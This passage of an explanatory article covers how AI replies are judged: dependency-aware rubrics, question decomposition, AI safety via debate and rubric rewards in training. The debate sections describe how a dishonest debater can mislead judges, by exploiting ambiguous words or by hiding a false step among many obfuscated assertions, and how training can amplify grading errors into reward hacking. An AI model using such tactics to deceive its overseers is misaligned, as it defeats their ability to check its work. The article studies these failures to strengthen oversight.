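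The graph also beat the best of three established judging methods on each test, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. But when GLM-4.7 was the judge on HelpSteer2, the graph matched 36.1% of the reference scores, while a method modelled on Prometheus matched 37.1%. When choosing the better of two replies, the graph was right 80.6% of the time on one test and 83.6% on another, less than a point ahead of the best alternative on each. CheckEval was more accurate when it picked a winner (85.1% and 88.6%), but it called about a fifth of the pairs ties, which counted as errors.

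### Reducing credit gradually

Lv and colleagues introduced GEAR to limit the false credit that comes from failed preconditions. It reduces the credit for a criterion according to how strongly the criterion depends on its precondition and how likely the reply is to have met that precondition.

The judge first gives each criterion $i$ a probability $p_i$ that the reply meets it. Each link from a precondition $j$ to a criterion $i$ has a retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$, the share of credit that survives if the precondition fails. Lv and colleagues set this to 0.6 for a weak precondition and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 when the precondition determines whether the criterion applies at all. Starting with criteria that have no preconditions, GEAR calculates an adjusted probability $q_i$ for each criterion:

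$$q_i=p_i\prod_j\big(q_j+(1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

The product runs over all the preconditions of criterion $i$. A criterion with no preconditions keeps its original probability. The score is then the weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities, divided by the total of the positive weights. HealthBench uses the same formula with the judge's answers instead of adjusted probabilities.

Suppose the diagnosis is a strong precondition for the advice and a weak one for clarity. With equal weights, the strain reply's marks change as follows:

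| Criterion | Judge's probability | Calculation | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0 | no precondition | 0 |
| Evidence | 1 | no precondition | 1 |
| Advice | 1 | 1 × 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 × 0.6 | 0.6 |

Its score falls from 0.75 to 0.45. The reply that recognised the clot but was full of jargon met the precondition, so it keeps its score of 0.725. GEAR therefore ranks these two replies correctly with equal weights, whereas a plain sum did not.

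But a reply that gets only the diagnosis right scores 0.25, less than the strain reply, so the weights still matter. GEAR can't make clarity count against a wrong reply, so the clearer of two replies that miss the clot still scores higher. It also can't make a list of danger signs worth more when the reply has missed the clot, because a failed precondition can only reduce another criterion's effect.

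The gradual reduction helps when a judge is unsure. Suppose a judge gives the diagnosis a probability of 0.4 on one reading and 0.6 on another, and gives the other three criteria 1 each time. If a hard gate removes all credit for advice and clarity when the diagnosis probability is below 0.5, the score rises from 0.35 to 0.90 between the two readings. Under GEAR, it rises from 0.67 to 0.78.

Lv and colleagues tested the rules by using them as rewards to train two small language models on medical, writing and legal tasks. A different judge model then marked the trained models' answers. These are the average scores across the three tasks:

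| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

These figures measure how good the trained models became, not how accurately each rule judges a reply. Still, GEAR also leads when a different rule does the final marking. On HealthBench's official test, which uses a weighted sum, models trained with GEAR scored 61.5 and models trained on a weighted sum scored 55.2. It is surprising that the models trained on a weighted sum did worse on a test that uses one. One possible explanation is that the small judge used in training made many mistakes, and GEAR reduced the credit a model could gain from some of them.

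People who compared 250 pairs of answers also preferred those from the GEAR-trained models in 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric and did not check the medicine or law as experts.

The hard gate probably did badly because it removed too much deserved credit. In 300 cases labelled by people, it kept only 23% of the credit on criteria whose preconditions the answer had met, while GEAR kept 65%. In a larger set of cases, identified from the judge's scores, the hard gate kept 19% and GEAR only 27%. GEAR's 27% is unexpectedly low, because a criterion with one precondition should keep at least half its credit if the judge rates the precondition as more likely met than not. The reductions may build up when preconditions have their own preconditions.

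### Who draws the graph, and what if it is wrong?

In both methods, a language model draws the graph before it receives any reply, so it can't tailor the rule to a particular reply. But the graph can still misrepresent the rubric. The automatic check in Graph-Structured Rubrics ensures only that the graph can run. Chen and colleagues relied on whether the final scores improved, and did not have people check whether the graphs meant the same as the rubrics.

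Two people checked a sample of Lv and colleagues' links and accepted most of them as real. The model had given the right type to 87.3% of the accepted links, so about four in five of the sampled links were both real and of the right type.

If the model omits a link, replies keep credit they should lose. Without the link from diagnosis to advice, the strain reply would score 0.65 instead of 0.45. A false link lowers the scores of good replies. Suppose the model wrongly makes accurate evidence a strong precondition for the advice. A reply that recognises the clot and sends the man to a doctor, but misquotes its guideline, would then fall from 0.75 to 0.55.

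When Lv and colleagues rewired the graph's links at random, the trained Qwen model's average score was 65.6, only slightly below the 66.4 for a weighted sum. Correct links of equal strength raised the score to 70.0, and adding the correct link types raised it to 72.6. More than half of the gain over the weighted sum therefore came from knowing which criteria were linked. Making the reductions much stronger lowered the score to 68.0, so an evaluator who is unsure about a link does better to give it a mild effect.

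### Passing earlier answers forward

With either method, the judge who assesses the advice doesn't learn what another judge decided about the diagnosis. An evaluator could instead ask one judge about the diagnosis first, learn that the man may have a blood clot, and then ask a second judge, "Are rest and ice suitable for someone who may have a blood clot?" The second judge can answer correctly without seeing the rest of the reply.

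In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of arrangement for answering questions. A model wrote a list of sub-questions, some of which contained a placeholder for the answer to another sub-question. It answered the ones without placeholders, each in a separate context, then filled in the placeholders with those answers and continued until it had enough to answer the original question.

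The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests to compare this with two methods that keep everything in one context. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step before answering. In the other, it writes and answers sub-questions one after another.

They also tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. In one test, they inserted a mistake into a step and had the model continue from there. If the final answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on that step. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer.

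| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points but made the model much less likely to follow a wrong suggestion from the user. After the suggestion, accuracy was roughly 73% with separate contexts, 65% with chain of thought and 57% with sub-questions in one context. The separation probably helped because the model usually answered each sub-question without seeing the suggestion, which was visible throughout when everything was in one context.

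Because the final answer depends more on the steps, they explain the verdict better, but an early mistake is also more likely to change the verdict. If the first judge misses the clot, the second will be asked whether rest and ice suit a strained muscle, and will say yes.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, from around the time of Claude 1.3, and it sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without more context. Later experiments on judging give mixed evidence on whether separate calls reduce accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch found no clear difference between separate and joint calls, while Dev and colleagues found that separate calls made every judge less accurate on long agent records. Neither experiment passed answers from one call to the next.

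Other later work suggests what information to pass from one judge to the next. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that most judges' scores moved towards earlier scores they had seen. It therefore seems safer to tell the second judge that the man may have a clot than that the diagnosis scored zero. Explaining the purpose of the whole task can also help. When researchers told people how each subtask related to the overall question, the worst failures at detecting deception did not recur.

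An evaluator can also write the precondition into the later question. The question about advice would become "Is the diagnosis right, and does the advice follow from it?" Lv and colleagues did this for every link in their graphs and then used a plain weighted sum. Averaged over both trained models, the score rose from 66.5 to 70.2, a little over half of the gain from GEAR, which reached 73.3. This approach needs no special aggregation rule, but the question now covers two things. Each judge also has to assess the diagnosis again, so two judges may disagree about it.

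### Asking how the criteria relate

Someone has to find the dependencies before an evaluator can use them. An average HealthBench rubric has about 120 ordered pairs of criteria. Lv and colleagues first had a model classify each criterion as a core requirement, a useful extra, a penalty or a condition that determines whether others apply. They then considered only plausible kinds of link, so a useful extra could not be a precondition for a core requirement. That left about 21 pairs per rubric. The model classified each pair as unrelated or as one of GEAR's three types of link, and after further checks about half of the pairs were classified as links.

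In the examples from the model's instructions, explaining that a patient's potassium level is normal is a strong precondition for concluding that low potassium is unlikely to be the cause, while suggesting a muscle strain is a weak precondition for recommending warm compresses. Two criteria that merely share a topic should not be linked.

Pairs can't reveal every dependency, because some combinations matter only as a whole. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) describes a rule that accepts an option if it does well enough on a sufficient combination of criteria. To find those combinations for the calf reply, an evaluator could ask a doctor whether correct diagnosis and advice would be enough even with inaccurate evidence. If the doctor says yes, the evaluator doesn't need to ask about the same combination with clear writing added. If the doctor also says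 that no combination is enough without the right diagnosis, the strain reply fails. Four criteria have 16 combinations, but 11 have 2,048, so asking about each one soon becomes impractical unless most answers follow from earlier ones.

The answers may also change once people see the results, as Shankar found with criteria. In the same work, a buyer's rule classifies three cars as good. The buyer then notices that one takes 29.6 seconds to accelerate and decides that this is too slow. Adding a limit of 29.5 seconds removes that car without affecting the others.

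An evaluator can also ask a question about the particular reply, such as "After reading this, would the man see a doctor today?" This could catch a warning that comes too late in the reply, or advice that contradicts an earlier paragraph. Graph-Structured Rubrics and GEAR both fix their graphs beforehand, so neither would add such a question in response to a particular reply. The question also loses part of the benefit of splitting the evaluation, because the judge has to read the whole reply and weigh several things at once.

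### Leaving the overall verdict until last

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes making separate assessments, then reaching an overall judgement without a formula. The method, called the Mediating Assessments Protocol, is for decisions such as whether to buy a company. The people deciding choose a few key questions in advance and rate the company on each, using only the evidence on that question. They discuss the overall decision only after they have all the ratings, unless a single finding, such as accounting fraud, is enough to rule out the purchase.

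The protocol has no fixed weights, partly because executives want room to consider how the criteria interact. It does give some questions priority, such as whether a new technology works at all, which comes before its cost. In the calf example, a doctor who saw a wrong diagnosis beside top marks for advice and clarity would know at once that those marks meant little.

The main evidence comes from job interviews. In the 1950s, Kahneman replaced the Israeli Army's overall ratings of recruits with separate scores on six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted recruits' later performance better than the old intuitive ratings did. An intuitive rating given after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best prediction. There is much less evidence for the protocol itself. A venture capital firm that adopted it believed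 that some of its decisions had improved, but Kahneman and colleagues expected measuring the effects to take years.

Other research on selection is less favourable to a final intuitive verdict. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled studies that predicted job performance or grades. Combining the information by overall judgement gave consistently and substantially less accurate predictions than using a rule. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) also report that rules match or outperform holistic judgement in selection, though practitioners rarely use them.

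These findings are consistent with the army result, where the best prediction combined the intuitive rating with the average. But they are evidence against letting a final impression replace the rule. They may apply less to rubrics with strong dependencies. A recruit's punctuality is probably still worth something if the recruit isn't sociable, whereas advice for the wrong illness may be worth nothing.

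Delaying the verdict can also let the halo effect return at the last step. The separate marks are made before anyone has formed an overall impression, but good prose can still sway the person weighing them. Feuer and colleagues found that LLM judges' overall verdicts often differ from what their own criterion scores would predict, though those judges gave all their scores in one output and so did not follow the protocol. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the part of the verdict that the scores don't explain as bias. That seems too strong, because a judge may be right to mark a reply down for its late warning even if no criterion covers it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a similar option in which a judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single score.

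An evaluator can limit the harm from dependent criteria by locking the separate marks before anyone gives the overall verdict. Sadler saw teachers change their marks on the criteria to fit their impression of an essay, and locking the marks would prevent this.

The evaluator must also decide whether the final judge sees the reply again or only the marks. Rereading the reply would let the judge notice the late warning, which the marks alone don't show, but the judge could also be swayed by its style. If the judge does reread it, the evaluator can compare the judge's verdict with a score from a fixed rule and look more closely at the replies on which the two differ most.

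## How does debate divide an evaluation, and when does that fail?

In debate, an opponent finds a fault in a particular reply and then chooses the question, whereas in most of the methods so far someone writes the questions before any judge looks for faults. If a system defends the strain reply, its opponent might point to the long flight and object that the reply never rules out a clot. The judge then has to settle only that point, whether or not it was on anyone's list. The opponent could just as well object that a warning comes too late in the text.

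All of this depends on the opponent being able to find the fault, and sometimes it can't.

### One path through a tree of claims

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game between two AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

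In their example, two systems are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that express service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions the beaches or the weather. The full case for Bali is a tree of every point and counterpoint, but the judge follows only one path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree because a strong opponent would have raised its best objection, and if that one fails, the others probably would too.

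A small tree of claims shows how much judging this saves. Suppose one system, the defender, claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16. (There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.) In each round, the defender splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and the challenger picks the half it thinks is wrong.

| Disputed range | Defender's count, lower half | Defender's count, upper half | Challenger picks |
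|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 | 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 1 | 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The two counts must add up to the disputed total, so a false total forces the defender to give a false count for at least one half. In the end the defender has to claim that 9 is prime. The judge has checked four additions and tested one number, whereas checking the whole count would take 15 additions and 16 tests. Doubling the range adds only one round, so for about a million numbers the judge needs 20 additions and one test.

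A sound argument of 121 steps would almost never pass Ought's step-by-step judging, even if judges pass each sound step 90% of the time. In a debate where the judge rules on only one disputed step, the argument would pass 90% of the time. That figure assumes the disputed step is typical, but a dishonest opponent will look for the step the judge is most likely to get wrong. If the opponent could predict the judge's mistakes perfectly, a sound argument would pass only when the judge would have passed all 121 steps. Debate always reduces the amount of judging, but it makes the judge's mistakes less harmful only if the debaters can't predict them.

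Irving and colleagues also described the saving in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a simple, fast algorithm. This algorithm can handle problems in the class NP, such as Sudoku-like puzzles, if it only checks proposed solutions. Judging debates of many rounds lets it handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. This result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy for debates judged by people.

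The challenger can also name the faulty step directly, without working down the tree. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge then has to read. Suppose a calculation has $m$ simple steps, each with two inputs and a yes/no result, and the defender writes down every result. The challenger gives the number of one step, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits. The judge reads that number, the step's result and its two inputs:

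$$\log_2 m + 3 \text{ bits}$$

For a calculation of about a million steps, that is 23 bits. The debaters do no less work, since the defender still has to write out a million results and the challenger has to find the wrong one. The proof assumes that both can do any calculation.

### A word that changes its meaning

Most arguments leave more room for misunderstanding than the prime number example does. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates that a team at OpenAI staged between people in 2019. The debaters argued about physics questions that confused the judges. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form debates, even very capable judges who spent about an hour were unreliable, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The team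 therefore made the debaters break their arguments into short claims and pick one to examine in the next round.

Dishonest debaters could then exploit ambiguous words. One question was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would make the water spill only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater could use the first meaning when challenged on the increase and the second when challenged on the spill.

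A judge who follows one branch hears only one of the two meanings. Isolated judges could make the same mistake together, with one accepting the increase and another accepting the spill. (The discursive dilemma is different, because it comes from counting votes.)

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about which branch the debate took afterwards, so it can't pick the meaning that suits that branch. With a language model, making the copy only requires deleting the later messages from its context. Cross-examination uses isolation, as factored evaluation does, but it isolates copies of the debater instead of isolating the judges from one another.

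In the iceberg example, the challenger would ask a copy whether "displacement" covers the air. If the copy says it covers only the ice, the challenger attacks the step from the increase to the spill. If the copy includes the air, the challenger attacks the claim of an increase. If different copies give different answers, the challenger shows the judge the contradiction. Debaters could ask a question about ten times, but the judge had little extra to read because they quoted only the exchange they wanted, with the question and the answer limited to 200 characters each.

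In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class at least as large, because the judge no longer needs a full description of each intermediate stage. In practice, a dishonest debater may refuse to commit to any meaning. Barnes and colleagues hoped that such evasive answers, when quoted, would count against the debater, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

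### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination helps a challenger that knows where the fault is. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had run into arguments whose fault neither debater could locate. They called these obfuscated arguments, and their case that debate can't deal with them goes as follows:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
2. The argument for it has many steps and needs all of them, but a few are wrong.
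3. Neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
4. There are too many steps to find a wrong one by checking at random.
5. Some sound arguments are just as long and also need every step, and a dishonest opponent can say of them, too, that there must be a mistake somewhere.
6. The honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there were one.

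The judge therefore can't tell obfuscated arguments from sound ones. If the judge accepted every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, they would accept the obfuscated ones, but if they rejected every long argument that an opponent doubts, they would reject the sound ones too.

The third premise may seem odd, since the dishonest debater wrote the argument and ought to know where it cheated. But Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic that hides the flaw even from its author. To defend a false claim $F$, the debater picks some statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts two things:

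$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A\Rightarrow F$$

In logic, "if $A$ then $F$" is false only when $A$ is true and $F$ is false. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, the second if $A$ is true and the first if $A$ is false, and the debater doesn't know which. To defend $A$, it picks another uncertain statement $B$ and asserts $B\Rightarrow A$ and $(B\Rightarrow A)\Rightarrow A$. It splits $A\Rightarrow F$ in the same way with a third statement. Exactly one of the resulting four assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

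Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions, one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one. Because each assertion is about 99.9% likely to be true, isolated judges who each assessed one would have good reason to pass it.

The sixth premise looks the most open to challenge. A computer can prove that a large number has factors without finding them. A debater who claims that such a number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains none. Its opponent knows that at least one range contains a factor, but not which one. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that a factor is much easier to miss than an error in the proof.

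Barnes and Christiano found honest and obfuscated arguments harder to tell apart in physics. For every physics question they had been studying, it seemed possible to write an obfuscated argument that resembled an honest one. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater. An expert who has seen many similar arguments may sense that one is suspicious, but find it hard to justify that suspicion to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it isn't clear how many of the obfuscated arguments would have survived a determined search.

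They believed that the problem affects iterated amplification as well as debate. Because of it, they could trust only arguments that are small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring the defender to write the whole argument in steps that a person could check. In the simplest version, the defender carries out the task and records every step, the challenger names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The defender cannot hide a flaw because the challenger can go through the entire record.

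Many steps depend on human opinion, and people disagree, so the full version uses probabilities:

1. At each step, the defender states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. The two systems together draw a random number, which settles the answer with that probability, and the work continues from there.
3. The challenger can stop the debate at any step.
4. If it does, the judge collects many human answers to that one question. The defender loses if the share of yes answers is too far from the probability it gave.

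One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the challenger objects, human raters assess that study, and the defender wins if about three quarters of them agree that it is flawed.

An honest debater can win without doing much more work than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. When answers are uncertain, the judge reaches the right verdict at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this accuracy. The number of human answers needed doesn't grow with the length of the task.

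That last guarantee holds only if small changes in people's opinions don't affect the result too much. If the probability of a yes changes by at most $\epsilon$ on every question, the probability of the final result must change by less than $K\epsilon$, for some fixed number $K$. The number of human answers needed grows with $K^2$. A task can be so sensitive that $K$ is as large as its number of steps, in which case the method doesn't reduce the number of human answers needed.

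The number of human answers needed can also be large even if it doesn't grow. With $K=1$, the published protocol's constants require about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. Those constants were convenient for the proof, and a practical version could surely use far fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't establish how few would be enough.

The requirement to write everything down is harder to relax. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI system's reasoning may be short while a version people can check is too long for it to write. A doctor might recognise a likely clot in seconds, but justifying every part of that judgement to a layperson would take far longer. The method also depends on the debaters predicting human answers accurately and on those answers being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are reliably wrong about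 some questions.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

The second formal reply lets the debaters go back to exploring one path, but no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover answers a yes/no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
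2. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the second and third steps on that subclaim until they reach something that a person can judge.

The prover earns a reward when it correctly predicts how the estimator's probability for a claim will differ from what the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply. In the last round, human judgement replaces the subclaims.

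Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, and neither system knows which one of them is false. In ordinary debate, the challenger would have to pick one and would usually pick wrongly. Here, the estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true one, and the estimator's probability for it is off by only 0.1, so the prover gains very little from hiding the flaw.

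The estimator gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims because the subclaims are correlated. If it treated the ten as independent, each with a 90% chance of being true, it would give all ten together a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$). But one of them must be false. By assigning probabilities to combinations, it can give each subclaim a 90% chance and all ten together no chance. Barnes and Christiano had already met this problem with two claims that couldn't both be true, and had the honest debater give the first a 50% chance and the second no chance if the first was true.

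This solves part of the problem that Bowkis and colleagues raised about recombining correlated sub-judgements. It doesn't help with mistakes that the people judging the final step share. It also requires a lot of computation, because ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations and the bound on the estimator's work contains the cube of that number. The prover must therefore split each claim into only a few parts.

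The main assumption is stability, which means that small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Let $z_i$ be the correct answer to subclaim $i$, $z'_i$ an answer that may be wrong, and $M$ the rule that turns the answers into a conclusion. The argument is $\rho$-stable at that point if, for every $\epsilon>0$ and every way of distributing the errors:

$$P(z'_i\neq z_i)\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } i\quad\Rightarrow\quad P\big(M(z')\neq M(z)\big)\le\rho\,\epsilon$$

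The definition of stability limits how often each subclaim is wrong, but allows the errors to be correlated in any way. An earlier version used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrected the error.

To see what $\rho$ measures, suppose that 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works and 4 find that it doesn't. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. In the worst case, two of the eight, chosen at random, are always wrong. Each of the eight is then wrong a quarter of the time, but the conclusion fails every time, so $\rho$ is 4. Now suppose that an argument needs all ten of its steps and that one random step is always wrong. Each step fails a tenth of the time and the conclusion fails every time, so $\rho$ is 10, which is the least stable an argument with ten subclaims can be.

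Stability protects an honest prover from a dishonest estimator. Without it, if an argument needs all ten of its steps, the estimator can deny a true conclusion while lowering its probability for each step by only 0.1. The prover knows that the conclusion is right but can earn little reward on any single step.

If the argument is stable and an honest prover can answer all its subclaims, the prover's expected reward is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ after $d$ levels of splitting, whatever the estimator does. An estimator with comparable computing power can reduce a lying prover's average reward roughly in proportion to how often the prover lies. The second guarantee holds even for unstable arguments, so the method fails by rejecting sound arguments rather than by accepting false ones.

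Several warning signs can support the claim that a doctor should examine the man's swollen calf today, so the claim can still hold if one of them is wrong. The claim that he can safely treat it at home requires ruling out every dangerous cause, and an honest prover might fail to do that even if the man has only strained a muscle. That failure is tolerable here, but a mathematical proof usually depends on every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such claims by computer instead.

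Their guarantees concern average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular one. The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it uses the correct answers, which nobody has, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

### Whether debate helps real judges

No published experiment seems to compare debate directly with asking separate questions about the same work. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. In many early experiments, the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Debate did well in those experiments, but part of the gain may have come from the debaters quoting the text.

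In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see everything. A model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

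| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small differences could easily be chance, and the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to report the objection as an opinion and checked less itself. With only five pairings, this explanation is tentative.

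Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, which resembles a separate question written by someone who has already looked for the fault. An evaluator could add such a question to a checklist with one more call. But in these tasks, the critic could often name something the judge could check immediately, such as an input on which the program fails. The later rounds are supposed to help when the first objection is too hard to judge, and the experiment probably contained few such cases.

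People also seem to benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

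The rise of 16 points probably overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group, and it finished only about 9 points ahead. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller effect in the same direction for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

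Debate had mixed effects on LLM judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. When the judges had no assigned prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so persuasive arguments for wrong statements had more chances to mislead them than good arguments had to correct them.

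Using several judges helped more when the judges were people than when they were models. A weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining LLM judges brought a significant gain. When copies of one model discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer changed its answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, even when the right minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed on panels of different models.

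## What happens when a model is trained on the separate scores?

When judges grade finished work, a gap in the rubric affects only the scores of replies with the flaw it misses. Training is a harder test because the model changes in response to the scores. Suppose 1 reply in 100 scores well although a doctor would reject it. A judge who grades 1,000 replies makes ten mistakes. In training, those ten replies earn high rewards, so the model writes more like them, and a rare mistake can become the usual result. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls training the "natural stress test" for this kind of judging.

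A judge that reliably rejects terrible answers can have high average accuracy and still be poor at telling an excellent answer from one that only looks excellent. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward's accuracy among the best answers matters most, because training pushes the model towards them.

### The training loop

In a typical version of the loop, *Rubrics as Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, in a separate run, on about 20,000 science questions.

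1. For each question, a stronger model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, uses the criteria to give each answer a score.
4. The training program compares each score with the others for the same question.
5. It adjusts the model to make the answers that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. Then the loop continues with new questions.

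If $R_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the scores in its group, the comparison in step 4 is:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a model writes four replies about the swollen calf, and they score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Their values of $A$ are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the reply that mistook the clot for a strain is the one that scored 0.75, the model learns to write more replies like it. A criterion that all four replies meet raises every score equally, so the model learns nothing from it.

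The researchers compared two ways of using the rubric in step 3. The first used a weighted sum of separate verdicts as the reward. The second used a single rating from 1 to 10, given by one judge that read the whole rubric. They also trained models on a 1-to-10 rating from a judge that had no rubric.

The single judge, which had the whole rubric and did not score the criteria separately, did best overall. In relative terms, it beat the rating without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The weighted sum also improved on the untrained model, but the researchers found fixed weights hard to tune.

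GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% may come from learning what that judge likes. The multiple-choice test has an answer key and avoids this problem. Another part of the gain came from the reference answers, as a smaller experiment on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations shows:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
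| Whole rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Whole rubric, written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Whole rubric, written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer achieved about two thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9% without any rubric.

### Improving the criteria before training

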